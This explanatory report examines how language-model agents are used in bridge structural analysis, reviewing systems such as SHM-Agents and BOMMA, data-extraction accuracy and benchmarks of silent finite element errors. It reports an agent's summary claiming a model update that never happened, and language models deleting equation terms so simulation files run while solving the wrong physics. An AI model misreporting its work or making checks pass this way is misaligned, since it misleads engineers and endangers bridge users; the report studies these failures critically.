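# Checking language-model-driven structural analysis before it informs bridge maintenance

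## What does a language model do in the analysis of a bridge, and which decisions use the result?

Bridge maintenance keeps a bridge safe and open once it carries traffic. Engineers inspect the structure, measure how it behaves, calculate how much load it can carry, and then repair it, limit its traffic or leave it alone. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now coordinate parts of this work in experimental systems. In a language-model-driven analysis, the model plans the steps, prepares inputs or code, calls engineering software and interprets the results, whether or not it computes any numbers itself.

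### The maintenance cycle and its decisions

Inspectors visit the bridge at intervals and record cracks, rust, leaking joints and worn bearings. Some bridges, mostly long ones, also carry sensors for vibration, strain, cable force, temperature and the weight of passing trucks. Engineers call this structural health monitoring. 交通运输部's *公路长大桥梁结构监测时空大数据应用指引* (2024), a Chinese transport ministry guide for long-span highway bridges, is an attempt to use such data in management and maintenance. If the findings raise a doubt, an engineer makes a structural assessment, calculating whether the bridge in its present state can still carry its loads. The owner then decides whether to intervene, and the cycle repeats from the next inspection.

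A bridge's owner usually chooses among six options: do nothing, inspect again sooner, monitor, restrict loads (for example, with a weight limit or a lane closure), strengthen the bridge, or close it. An analysis that overstates the bridge's strength leaves people driving over a hazard, while one that understates it can send trucks on a detour for years and use up money that a worse bridge needed.

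The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reported in July 2026 that 43.7% of US bridges were in good condition in 2025, 49.6% in fair condition and 6.7% in poor condition. It projects a $373 billion funding gap for bridges between 2024 and 2033. A good analysis could probably save the most money on bridges in fair condition, since preserving one costs less than dealing with a bridge in poor condition.

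Bridge maintenance decisions draw on four kinds of analysis. For a steel girder with rust on its lower flange, a condition analysis identifies the damage and its severity, including how many millimetres of steel the girder has lost and where. A structural analysis calculates how the girder responds to load, including how far it bends under a heavy truck and how high the stresses get. Because nobody knows the loads or the strength of the steel exactly, a reliability analysis estimates how likely the load is to exceed the strength. A fatigue analysis estimates how many more trucks can cross before repeated loading makes a crack grow at a weld, even though no single truck comes close to breaking the girder. A condition finding alone may be enough to bring the next inspection forward, but a weight limit usually needs a structural calculation.

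### The terms

For structures much more complicated than a single beam, engineers mostly use finite element analysis, which *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the dominant approach. The engineer divides the structure into small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. Each element has a stiffness, and the software combines these stiffnesses into one system of equations. In the simplest, linear case this is Ku = f, where K holds the stiffnesses, u lists the unknown displacements of the nodes, and f lists the loads on them. The software solves for u, then uses the displacements to calculate strains and stresses.

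The engineer then compares the result with a limit state, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Engineers write this as a function g that is zero or negative at failure. In the simplest case g = R − S, resistance minus load effect. For example, if the rusty girder spans 20 metres, its ends turn freely on their supports, and a truck puts 400 kN on its midpoint, the largest bending moment, excluding the effect of the girder's own weight, is PL/4 = 400 × 20 / 4 = 2,000 kN·m. If the girder can resist 2,600 kN·m, g is 600 kN·m and it passes, but if rust has cut the resistance to 1,900 kN·m, g is −100 kN·m and it fails.

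The same girder illustrates three terms that people often confuse. Verification means showing that the software implements and solves its equations correctly, for example that it returns the 2,000 kN·m the formula gives for this beam. Validation means showing that the model represents the real structure well enough for the intended decision. If someone models the ends as rigidly fixed, the software will correctly compute a maximum moment of PL/8, or 1,000 kN·m, but that is half the correct value for a bridge whose ends rotate freely. This is a silent error because the run finishes with a plausible number and no warning. Assurance is the broadest term and means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can examine, that a result is fit for a stated use.

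A solver is conventional software that computes a numerical result from a defined model by a fixed procedure. Ansys, a commercial program, and OpenSeesPy, an open-source Python library, both do this for finite element models. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and it produces the numbers in its answers the same way. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a solver or a database, and act on what they return.

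*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested Llama-3.3 70B, a fairly small open model from 2024, on structural problems. The model showed a qualitative grasp of mechanics, but its numerical results were not reliable enough for engineering, so the agent in that work writes OpenSeesPy code and leaves the calculation to the solver. Language models have improved a great deal since, and a current one would very likely do better on the same problems. Leaving the calculation to a solver still makes sense, because anyone can rerun a fixed procedure and test it against known answers.

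### One request, step by step

*SHM-Agents* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind from Harbin Institute of Technology in China, tested on a real cable-stayed bridge. The bridge has six lanes, eleven acceleration sensors that take 50 readings a second, and a weigh-in-motion system, which weighs moving vehicles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does the planning. Before asking questions, users must upload an Ansys finite element model of the bridge, the weigh-in-motion data, and the construction and inspection documents.

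Three agents run the process. One writes the plan, one hands out the steps and looks at each result, and one writes the summary. Eight more do specialist jobs, such as repairing faulty sensor data, identifying how the bridge vibrates, generating traffic or estimating fatigue damage. One of the eight writes and runs Python code for simple tasks that the others do not cover, so the accuracy of those calculations depends on the code the language model writes.

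In one of the published dialogues a user asks for the displacement at the middle of the span under ten seconds of traffic. The request goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user asks for the displacement in ordinary language | A person |
| Planning | The system sets out two tasks: generate traffic, then compute the response | Language model |
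| Data retrieval | The system draws ten seconds of vehicles from a traffic model fitted to the weigh-in-motion data | A trained statistical model, on the language model's command |
| Model building | The system places the vehicles on lanes in the uploaded finite element model | People made the model beforehand; conventional code adds the load |
| Solver run | Ansys computes the displacements | Solver |
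| Interpretation | The system plots the mid-span displacement and describes the outcome | Conventional code for the plot, language model for the text |
| Recommendation | None: the dialogue ends with the plot | The engineer who reads it |

Systems differ most in how they get the bridge model. SHM-Agents is given an existing one, while in other systems the language model builds it. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) splits this work among several agents. One works out the coordinates of the nodes and which members connect them, another turns this into OpenSeesPy code, a "Model Validation Agent" checks the code for consistency, and another adds the loads. The solver then analyses whatever structure the language model has described. The consistency check is not validation in the sense above, because it does not compare the model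 with a real frame. Flat frames are also easier to model than bridges. A realistic model can take hundreds to thousands of steps to build, according to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, and any step can introduce an error.

When a specialist agent in SHM-Agents runs into an error, the allocating agent rewrites the command and tries again, or reports to the user that it cannot continue. This helps with crashes but much less with wrong results that raise no error, because only an error triggers a retry in the published procedure.

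The write-up can also be wrong, as seems to happen in SHM-Agents. In another dialogue, a user asks how reliable the bridge is at present. The system reports a failure probability of 0.18%, equivalent to a reliability index of 2.91 (higher is safer), and its summary says the calculation used "the updated finite element model". Updating means adjusting a model until it matches measurements from the real bridge. But Bao and colleagues list model updating and damage identification among the algorithms they have yet to implement, although their abstract includes both among the tasks the system can perform. The user had not mentioned an updated model. The phrase first appears in the language model's plan and is carried over into the final answer.

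Unless somebody updated the model by hand, the summary describes a step that never took place. The 0.18% may be right for the model the software used, but an owner who read the summary would think the figure was based on measurements of the bridge, and might skip the check that would have shown that it wasn't.

Bao and colleagues report that the system's "operational accuracy" with GPT-4o is above 95%. They add that the final results depend on the underlying specialised algorithms.

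### BOMMA and what its scores measure

Some systems go on to the recommendation. Smarsly, Chmelnizkij and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Structural Health Monitoring Using Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to turn the output of a damage-detecting neural network into maintenance advice, as a proof of concept. A larger attempt is BOMMA, the Bridge O&M Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System, which another Harbin team presented in November 2026. (O&M stands for operation and maintenance.)

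*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BOMMA, a system in which a language model called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash splits an instruction into tasks and gives them to subagents. Each subagent calls a tool and judges whether the output answers its task. If the evidence is weak, it looks for another tool, and continues until it finds an answer, runs out of options or reaches a limit on attempts. Two of the seven main tools look for hidden damage in sensor records. The other five check the quality of sensor data, track vehicles and their weights across the bridge, describe visible damage in photographs, issue early warnings and search a store of expert knowledge. Several of the seven are trained neural networks, and none is a finite element solver.

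Two of these tools inform the owner's decision almost directly. The early-warning tool estimates the chance of failure over a coming period as 1 − ∏(1 − pₛ), where pₛ is the failure probability in each interval s. It recommends closing the bridge when this chance exceeds a threshold, which it sets by minimising expected cost. The knowledge tool supports maintenance advice by searching a network of facts about components, defects, hazards and repairs. A language model extracted these facts from old inspection reports written by experienced engineers.

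Luo and colleagues tested BOMMA on 3,492 instructions, of which 2,460 were simple (one tool) and 1,032 composite (two to five tools). They measured scheduling recall, the share of expected tool calls for which the system chose the right tool, gave it the right parameters and got a result back. Recall was 99.40% for composite instructions but 85.37% for simple ones, which means about 360 simple instructions failed. Recall was only 58.26% for the vehicle-tracking tool, largely because people who knew only the tools' names wrote instructions too brief for the system to match.

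The harder, composite instructions probably score better than the simple ones partly because their score gives credit for each correct tool, while a simple instruction either succeeds or fails. The system's memory also raises their score. Of the composite instructions, 412 came from experienced users who had set up phrases in the system beforehand, such as "routine inspection" for a fixed list of tools. When the team switched the memory off, recall on those 412 instructions fell by 51.07%.

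The remaining headline figure is a BERT F1 score of 95.35%, which compares BOMMA's written explanations of what its tools did with explanations by the people who made the tools. An older language model, BERT, turns each token into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The score pairs each token in one text with its closest match in the other, averages the similarities in both directions and combines the two averages. Two reports that differ only in whether a cable has lost 3% or 30% of its cross-section would score as nearly identical because nearly every token matches exactly, even though an engineer would treat them very differently.

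The published figures measure whether BOMMA picks the expected tool and whether its explanations resemble an expert's, but not whether its conclusions about a bridge are correct. Luo and colleagues refer readers to separate papers for the accuracy of the individual tools. An agent could call the right damage detector with the right parameters, describe the result in an expert's words, and still report nonexistent damage or miss real damage.

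BOMMA did handle incomplete instructions well. When an instruction left out necessary information, such as the structural parameters for an early warning, the system stopped and prompted the user for it, whereas a language model on its own might have made something up. Once users supplied the missing information, BOMMA completed all the instructions that had failed at first.

### How far bridge owners use such systems

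Bridge owners already use a fair amount of AI, but most of it helps people observe bridges, and little of it resembles the two Harbin systems. The operator of the Guandu Yellow River Bridge in central China uses drones, a digital twin (a virtual copy of the bridge) and automatic alerts for illegal parking and damaged facilities, according to Global Times' *China harnesses smart technologies to power transport upgrade* (2026). Colorado's transport department combines drones with image recognition for inspections, according to the US Department of Transportation briefing *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Asset Management*. In Japan, the company NTT ME and the city of Ina have built a system that covers an inspection from preparation to report. Trials with municipalities and consultants had not yet started when クラウド Watch reported on the system in September, in *NTT MEと長野県伊那市、ドローンとAIを活用した「橋梁点検システム」を共同開発*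 (2026).

The clearest example of a bridge owner using a language-model agent is in the Chinese city of Xiamen, described in 交通運輸部's *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), the transport ministry's collection of such agents. The city's bridge and tunnel maintenance centre and its partners have demonstrated their agent on the Tong'an Bridge and other large bridges, which have 2,453 components in total. The agent plans inspections, coordinates the equipment, recognises and measures defects, and writes the report. The operators supplied the performance figures, including a recognition accuracy above 90%. Although the agent's name also mentions assessment and diagnosis, the entry describes no structural calculation.

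More will probably follow in China, where the transport ministry and four other government departments issued a plan in 2026 to explore AI in the design, construction, management and maintenance of bridges. Xinhua reporter 樊 (2026) reported the plan in November in *智能建造助力交通基础设施建设提质增效*.

In the United States, Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, catalogued more than 60 uses of AI, mainly in state transport departments. They found that no state had "openly and widely adopted" AI for modelling deterioration or recommending treatments, and that this work was still being piloted and evaluated. However, they also describe the standard bridge-management programs as using machine learning for forecasts, so the distinction between pilot and adopted use is not entirely clear. The Illinois Department of Transportation is at an earlier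 stage, having begun a two-year project in May, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies for Data-Driven Bridge Management* (2026), to survey the available products and other states' policies.

Engineering firms have gone somewhat further. HDR, an American firm, has trained models on the national bridge inventory to forecast bridge conditions and compare repair strategies. It tested them on five to ten years of data withheld from training. ASCE reports that HDR's engineers decide what to do with the output. Another firm, Parsons, turns drone scans into three-dimensional structural models, but its technology chief for North American infrastructure does not consider them accurate enough for surveying.

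Engineers may use language models unofficially, which surveys of official adoption would miss. Egge and colleagues also describe a year-long pilot in which employees of 14 Pennsylvania state agencies used ChatGPT, mostly for writing, research and summaries. An engineer with a similar tool could use it to draft part of a calculation.

On the public record, language-model-driven structural analysis is still at the research stage. Neither Harbin team reports that an owner restricted, repaired or closed a bridge based on its system's output. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *State-of-the-Art and Prospects of Intelligence Technologies in Bridge Engineering*, conclude that existing methods cannot yet support highly reliable engineering decisions in complex service conditions. They still want agent systems for bridges to be a research priority and to be deployed on a large scale.

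## Are the data about the bridge's condition read correctly?

A structural calculation needs numbers for the bridge as it is now, such as the thickness of a corroded flange or the weight of the traffic. The language model often gets these numbers by reading documents that inspectors wrote for other engineers. The solver will still run if a number is misread, so somebody has to catch the error before the calculation starts.

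### What enters the analysis

Most of what an owner knows about a bridge is in its inspection reports, which mix ratings on a fixed scale with measurements and free text. Photographs show where the damage is, but a photograph of a rusty flange does not show how much sound steel is left under the rust. Non-destructive tests give some idea of what is inside the concrete. Ground-penetrating radar, for example, finds the steel reinforcing bars, and engineers plot the results as coloured maps of the deck. The analysis may also use sensor records, drawings that give the original dimensions, and maintenance logs that list later repairs.

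| Source | A possible misreading | What it changes in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | Inches taken for millimetres | Section loss |
| Photograph | Damage assigned to the neighbouring girder | Which member the model weakens |
| Non-destructive test map | Colour scale read backwards | Area of damaged concrete, and so the stiffness of the deck |
| Sensor record | A drifting strain gauge taken for a change in the bridge | Stiffness |
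| Drawing | Spans numbered from the wrong end | Location of the damage |
| Maintenance log | New road surface missed or misdated | Dead load (the bridge's own weight) |

Researchers have tried language models on most of these. Higashiwada and Chun (2026) use models that take both images and text to read bridge data from non-standard drawings, with a person in the loop. *Visual question answering for bridge damage inspection* (2026) describes a single model that names the component, the damage and its location in a photograph. *Large Language Models (Generative AI) for Enhanced Data Insights in Bridge Maintenance* (2025) covers a proof of concept that Transport for New South Wales ran on maintenance logs and inspection reports.

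Codes also change over time. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has replaced its 1995 coding guide for the national bridge inventory and set March 2026 as the date for the first data under the new specification. A program that compares a bridge's 2024 record with its 2026 record may have to translate between the two coding systems.

### A misread corrosion depth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The rusty 20-metre girder again carries the 400 kN truck, which causes a bending moment of 2,000 kN·m. The girder is 1,000 mm deep, with a 12 mm web and two flanges 310 mm wide and 30 mm thick. Its steel yields at 250 N/mm². The inspector wrote that the underside of the lower flange had lost 0.45 inches, which is 11.4 mm, but the language model stores the loss as 0.45 mm.

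The girder reaches its capacity when the steel at its bottom edge starts to yield, at a bending moment M = fI/y. Here f is the yield strength, I is the second moment of area (how well the section's shape resists bending), and y is the distance from the bottom edge to the level where the bending stress is zero.

| | No loss | 0.45 in lost (correct) | 0.45 mm lost (misread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower flange thickness | 30 mm | 18.6 mm | 29.6 mm |
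| I | 5.21 × 10⁹ mm⁴ | 4.22 × 10⁹ mm⁴ | 5.17 × 10⁹ mm⁴ |
| y | 500 mm | 555 mm | 502 mm |
| Capacity M | about 2,600 kN·m | about 1,900 kN·m | about 2,580 kN·m |
| g = M − 2,000 | 600 kN·m | −100 kN·m | 580 kN·m |

The girder fails the check, but the analysis passes it by a wide margin. (A real check would also include safety factors, the girder's own weight and buckling.) The misreading also hides a 19% loss of bending stiffness in the corroded part, so the calculated deflection is too small. The error can go unnoticed because 0.45 is a believable corrosion depth in either unit.

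### How well language models read inspection reports

The most detailed test on bridge reports, Omar and Moselhi's *Improved Information Extraction from Bridge Inspection Reports using Fine-tuned Generative Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), used GPT-3.5, a model that is now outdated. Omar and Moselhi took 9,430 records from 2,255 reports on concrete bridges in Québec. The model had to read each inspector's comment and assign a severity to five defects: corrosion, cracking, delamination (layers of concrete separating), scaling (the surface flaking off) and spalling (pieces breaking away). They used 285 hand-labelled records to fine-tune the model (train it further on this one task) and 662 to test it.

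The fine-tuned model classified between 98.64% and 99.09% of severities correctly, depending on the defect. Without fine-tuning, it classified 61.63% correctly for spalling. A current model would very likely do much better than that, even without fine-tuning.

Even at 99% accuracy, the model made about 41 errors on the test records, six to nine for each type of defect, judging by the published rates. Up to 6% of those records therefore had at least one wrong severity. Omar and Moselhi then ran the model on the other 8,483 records. If the error rate for corrosion was the same as in the test, about 100 of those records now have the wrong corrosion severity.

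A correct severity class may also be too coarse for a structural calculation. The Québec manual puts visibly rusty reinforcement that has lost up to 30% of its cross-section in a single class. An engineer who knows only the class cannot tell whether a bar has lost 5% or 30%, and has to go back to the measurement or assume a 30% loss.

Long reports pose a different problem because the model must first find the right passage. *Automatic bridge inspection database construction through hybrid information extraction* (2024), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, uses fixed rules to pick out the tables in Chinese reports of up to hundreds of pages. One rule looks for four columns, the first titled "Defect description". A fine-tuned language model then reads the tables the rules find. This works as long as the inspection firm keeps its format. If the firm added a fifth column, the rule would presumably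 skip the table, and the bridge would appear to have no defects.

*BridgeEQA* (2025) builds a set of test questions from 200 Vermont inspection reports with about 48 images each. The paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to parse the reports, and found frequent parsing errors and made-up content as the input got longer. It reran those reports with a stronger model and dropped any that still failed. Dropping reports is reasonable when building a benchmark, but a bridge owner can't do that, and the longest reports probably belong to the largest or most damaged bridges.

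Medicine offers a closer test of reading single numbers out of free text. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) tested this on Portuguese heart-examination reports. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached a value accuracy of 93.9%. Accuracy fell to 86.0% when the researchers forced its output into a fixed format, and fell to 73.4% when the prompt also contained examples. Engineers use fixed formats in their pipelines because other software can read them, but a correctly formatted table can still contain wrong numbers.

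### Test maps and sensor records

There is little evidence on how well language models read maps from non-destructive tests. In *Automated Interpretation of Non-Destructive Evaluation Contour Maps Using Large Language Models*, Darji, Liao and Liao (2025) asked nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, to describe five maps of one bridge in Mississippi. Two maps came from radar, and the other three showed electrical resistivity, the response to a small impact and the speed of surface waves. The researchers and one expert judged, yes or no, whether each model's descriptions were relevant, useful, broad and specific enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4 and CogVLM2 got a yes on all four criteria.

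Darji and colleagues conclude that such help can save time without compromising accuracy. Their test can't really show that, because they did not compare the descriptions with the actual deck, for instance by drilling cores where a model had reported delamination. They also call for experts to validate the output, because it was sometimes inconsistent.

A much larger study, *Bridge monitoring data analysis and automated report generation* (*Structural Health Monitoring*, June 2026), covers sensor records. It uses conventional code to screen and analyse the data and draw charts. A small language model, fine-tuned on material from four Chinese bridges, then describes each chart, combines the descriptions and writes an overall evaluation of the bridge.

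Two senior experts rated ten of these overall evaluations at an average of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for the best commercial model tested. The study also scored whether the monitoring data supported the conclusions, with 5 for supported, 3 for partially supported and 0 for unsupported. The average was 2.91, just below the score for partial support. A commercial model, GLM-4V-Plus, scored 2.88. With eight conclusions in each of ten evaluations, GLM-4V-Plus would close that gap if one of its conclusions moved from unsupported to partially supported.

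The scores may also overstate the model's ability. The test samples came from the same four bridges as the training samples, and the researchers made many of the abnormal samples by adding artificial drifts, steps and noise to healthy records. The main case study, the Mingzhou Bridge in Ningbo, is one of the four. The team later ran the system on ten bridges in service, but for these it mainly reports speed and volume (5,466 GB of data and more than 837,000 words of text).

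The language model made two mistakes with the Mingzhou Bridge data. It correctly identified March and April 2020 as an unusual period, but placed the problem "near Sensor #1" without any support in the data. An engineer who trusted that location would have inspected the wrong part of the bridge, or weakened the wrong part in the structural model. The model's traffic summary also did not mark where data were missing, so a reader could not tell a week with little traffic from a broken sensor.

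During maintenance that spring, workers removed the deck's pavement, which made the bridge lighter and raised its natural frequencies. In the simplest case, the frequency is f = (1/2π)√(k/m), where k is stiffness and m is mass. If a bridge loses 5% of its mass, its frequency rises by about 2.6%. An analyst who missed the repair log and kept the old mass would conclude that the bridge had become 5% stiffer, and could overlook a real loss of stiffness of the same size.

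### What counts as the right answer

In the Québec test, an answer was correct if it matched a person's reading of the inspector's comment. This is a sensible test of reading, but it doesn't show whether the inspector was right.

FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) is still the main study of how consistently inspectors rate bridges. In it, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges, with the same instructions and tools. The study predicts that 68% of condition ratings fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. American ratings run from 0 to 9, with 7 and above counting as good and 4 and below as poor, so a component that deserves a 5 could plausibly be rated good or poor. A more recent study, *Quality of element level bridge inspection data*, also found significant variability when different inspectors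 assessed the same bridges under the more detailed system now in use.

Inspectors also miss cracks. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, had 30 inspectors on a lift examine painted steel specimens with 70 known cracks. On average they found 65% of the cracks; the best inspector found 86% and the worst 31%. Each also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist. Working from images does not seem to solve this. Campbell (2019), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, had inspectors, 19 of them at a desk, search for the same cracks with the help of drones, and the results again varied significantly.

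In *Experimental and Analytical Evaluation of the Strength of Selected Truss Members*, Lloyd, Campbell and colleagues at Purdue University (2019) checked how accurately inspectors measure section loss. They asked five inspectors to measure a corroded member from a dismantled bridge, then took it apart and measured the pieces. All five inspectors had overestimated the remaining steel, by 0.5% to 7.2%. On one plate that had rusted through near its top edge, an inspector who took a single reading overestimated the area by 28%. The inspectors had written thicknesses on a sketch without saying where they took them, so the researchers often had to guess what the notes meant, and a language model given the same notes would have to guess too.

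Lloyd and colleagues then gave four engineers the same inspection report and asked for a rating factor, which must be at least 1 for a member to carry the standard traffic load with the required margin. The engineers' answers for the corroded member ranged from 0.56 to 1.07, and the researchers' own was 0.79. One engineer had started from a cross-section more than three times too large. Human readings are therefore a poor standard for judging a language model, which may match them and still be far from correct.

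Differences between inspectors can mislead any analysis that treats changes in ratings as changes in the bridge. *LLM-Powered Report-Driven Markov Modelling for Large-Scale Predictive Bridge Maintenance in Japan* describes a pipeline in which a language model extracts ratings, damage and repairs for 10,000 components of 800 bridges. A Markov model then uses these data to estimate the probability that a component moves from one condition to another over time. The abstract describes the extraction as having "near-human accuracy" but gives no figure. It also reports reductions of 18% in expected cost and 23% in the risk of severe damage, though these are the model's forecasts, not observed results. If a component's rating worsens and then recovers, the component may have deteriorated and been repaired, or three inspectors may have rated it differently, and even perfect extraction would not settle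 which.

### Checks before the numbers are used

The easiest check is to have the language model return the page number and exact passage for every value, with the number and unit as the inspector wrote them. Conventional code can then confirm that the passage is on that page and convert the units. An engineer who sees "0.45 in" next to "0.45 mm" will spot the error in seconds, provided the source documents are still available.

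Range and unit rules catch cruder mistakes, such as a flange recorded as losing more steel than it originally had, but range rules would not catch the 0.45 mm. The rules should also keep missing data visible. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) gives a simple model, in which the software records malformed answers as "missing" and labels off-scale scores "invalid". A bridge pipeline that fills in a missing loss with zero makes an unmeasured flange look sound.

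Comparing measurements with the previous inspection would probably catch a misreading. Steel does not grow back, so if the last report recorded 10 mm of loss, a new value of 0.45 mm means a misreading, a repair or an earlier mistake. The comparison is weaker for ratings, since a change of one point is within the normal spread between inspectors.

To find out how often the model misreads, a second person can read a random sample of values from the source without seeing the model's answers. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) treats extraction as a measurement system. Its four reviewers assessed data extracted from 30 car recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 ratings were "fully correct". If n sampled values contain no errors, the true error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.05 when p = 3/n. So 300 values without an error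 put the rate below 1%. A sample of 60 values has only a 45% chance of containing an error if the true rate is 1%. Sampling can show that the extraction works in general, but the few values that decide the result need checking every time.

Sensor data need tests for missing, stuck, drifting and noisy signals. The June 2026 system sorts acceleration records into five classes, such as biased or noisy, and runs statistical outlier tests on slower signals. It fills short gaps with the average and leaves out badly corrupted stretches. A filter can remove the signal from a rare heavy truck along with the faults, so the report should list what the filter removed. Readings can also be checked against physics. A 100-metre steel deck grows by about 24 mm when it warms by 20°C. If the sensor at its end shows no movement, either the sensor has failed or the bearing has seized, and only somebody on site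 can tell which.

In 2001, American agencies checked inspections mostly by reviewing reports and re-inspecting some bridges, according to the survey in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I*. For a language-model-driven analysis, it makes more sense to choose return visits by how much they could change the result. The example girder fails if it has lost more than about 10 mm of flange. Another visit would hardly be worthwhile if the reported loss is 2 mm, but if it is 9 mm, an inspector should go back with an ultrasonic thickness gauge, whatever a later load test might show about the bridge as a whole. Lloyd and colleagues recommend taking readings no more than 3 inches (76 mm) apart on moderately corroded members and closer together on critical ones, with each reading's location recorded on the form.

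## How can a structural model run and still be wrong, and which checks show it?

Even if the language model reads every corrosion depth correctly, it can make mistakes in building the structural model that don't stop the solver. It might fix a girder's ends when they should be free to rotate, leave out a load, enter kilonewtons where the software expects newtons, give steel the stiffness of aluminium, or run a static analysis of a bridge that is vibrating. A solver stops if its equations have no solution, for example because nothing holds the structure in place. In all five cases the equations have a solution, so the run finishes without an error message.

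In more complicated analyses, the solver corrects its answer repeatedly, and the run has converged once the corrections become very small. Convergence means that the software has solved the equations in its input file, but those may be the wrong equations for the bridge. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same is true of finite element code that a language model writes itself.

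Such silent errors may be more common than errors that stop the run. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had language models build simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models (those anyone can download) failed to produce a running simulation for 9.9% of tasks. For another 17.1%, the simulation ran but contained hard-to-detect physical or geometric errors. People make these mistakes too. The best proprietary model found about as many errors in the researchers' own task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the first two levels of tasks.

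Agents are not very good at finding errors in a model that already runs. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), agents fixed a convergence failure on their own but struggled with physics errors that did not block convergence, and needed human help.

Even a warning may not prevent a wrong result. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary language into finite element models. If a user enters a Poisson's ratio above 0.49, meaning the material hardly changes volume when squeezed, the system issues a warning but continues with elements that can be far too stiff in bending. The rubber in many bridge bearings has a ratio in this range. An engineer who saw the warning might stop, but an agent that checks only for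 error codes would carry on.

### Comparing the equations: MooseBench

In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on MooseBench, a set of 220 test cases they published in May. The cases cover seven families of physics problems, and none models a bridge. All use MOOSE, an open-source finite element program whose input file lists the terms of the equation one by one. One entry might add heat conduction, another the change of temperature over time, and others the conditions at the edges.

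Because each entry always adds the same term, ordinary code can read the file and work out which equation MOOSE will solve. It also lists the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the coefficients it can see, and whether the problem changes over time. An expert wrote a correct input file for each case, and the same code turned that file into the reference list. The score for a language model's file is then

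score = 1 − (weight of the items that don't match) / (weight of all items).

Missing terms lower the score more than wrong coefficients do. Suppose the weights of the items in a case add up to 10, and the file gets a boundary condition with weight 2 wrong. The file scores 0.8, and Song and colleagues would count it as wrong because their threshold is 0.85.

They then compared two ways of repairing the files. The language model received either only the run log, with its error messages, or a list of the terms and conditions that did not match.

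| Language model | Feedback | Runs and matches | Runs but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run log | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Run log | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Run log | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 60.0% | 27.7% |

About half of the files that ran after being repaired using the log were wrong. With equation feedback, about a third were wrong, which is still far too many for an engineer to trust a file just because it runs.

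Repairing a file from its error messages can even cause the fault. If the entry for change over time refers to a material property that the file never defines, the run stops. A language model commonly deletes the entry. The file then runs, but it solves a steady-state problem instead of one that changes over time. For a bridge, this would be like losing the inertia term in a vibration analysis.

The score does not cover the mesh or the accuracy of the solution, and it is poor at detecting wrong coefficients. In 12.5% of the imperfect files, only coefficients or materials were wrong, and those files still scored 0.94 on average, so a girder with the wrong stiffness could easily pass. To count as running, a file only had to start a solve before the first error. However, when the team planted errors in 30 correct files, all 30 simulations converged.

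A more serious limit for practical use is the source of the reference list. For scoring, the list came from an expert's file, but during repair the system uses one that the language model extracted from the user's request. If the language model misreads the request, the list and the file being checked will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. This probably explains some of the roughly 30% of cases that stayed wrong. Stronger models released since the test would probably leave fewer cases wrong.

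### Asking the language model to explain a strange result

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) gives engineers who doubt a result good reason not to rely on what the language model says about it. In this case study, published in June, a researcher with no experience of the subject used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace that grows graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon.

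At one point the simulated graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, even though the run had converged, the coverage stayed between 0% and 100%, and the mass balance was almost perfect. Claude attributed the speed to the Damköhler number, a real quantity that compares the rate of a reaction with the rate at which material arrives. When asked again, it gave the same argument in more detail, and when asked a third time, it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. People who checked the model by hand found that one of the actual causes was an inverted formula for the density of the gas.

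In another run, GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage covered only the flow pattern, which is the same at any speed, so the error remained through 13 more prompts. An engineer who checks only whether a deflected shape looks right would miss a wrong load in the same way.

This case involved one novice and one furnace, so it gives little idea of how often such things happen. Still, Chiang and He's remedy would work for bridges. Before each stage, they set a numerical test based on a hand calculation, a balance or a published value, and they never accepted the assistant's explanation as evidence.

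### Frame benchmarks with over 90% accuracy

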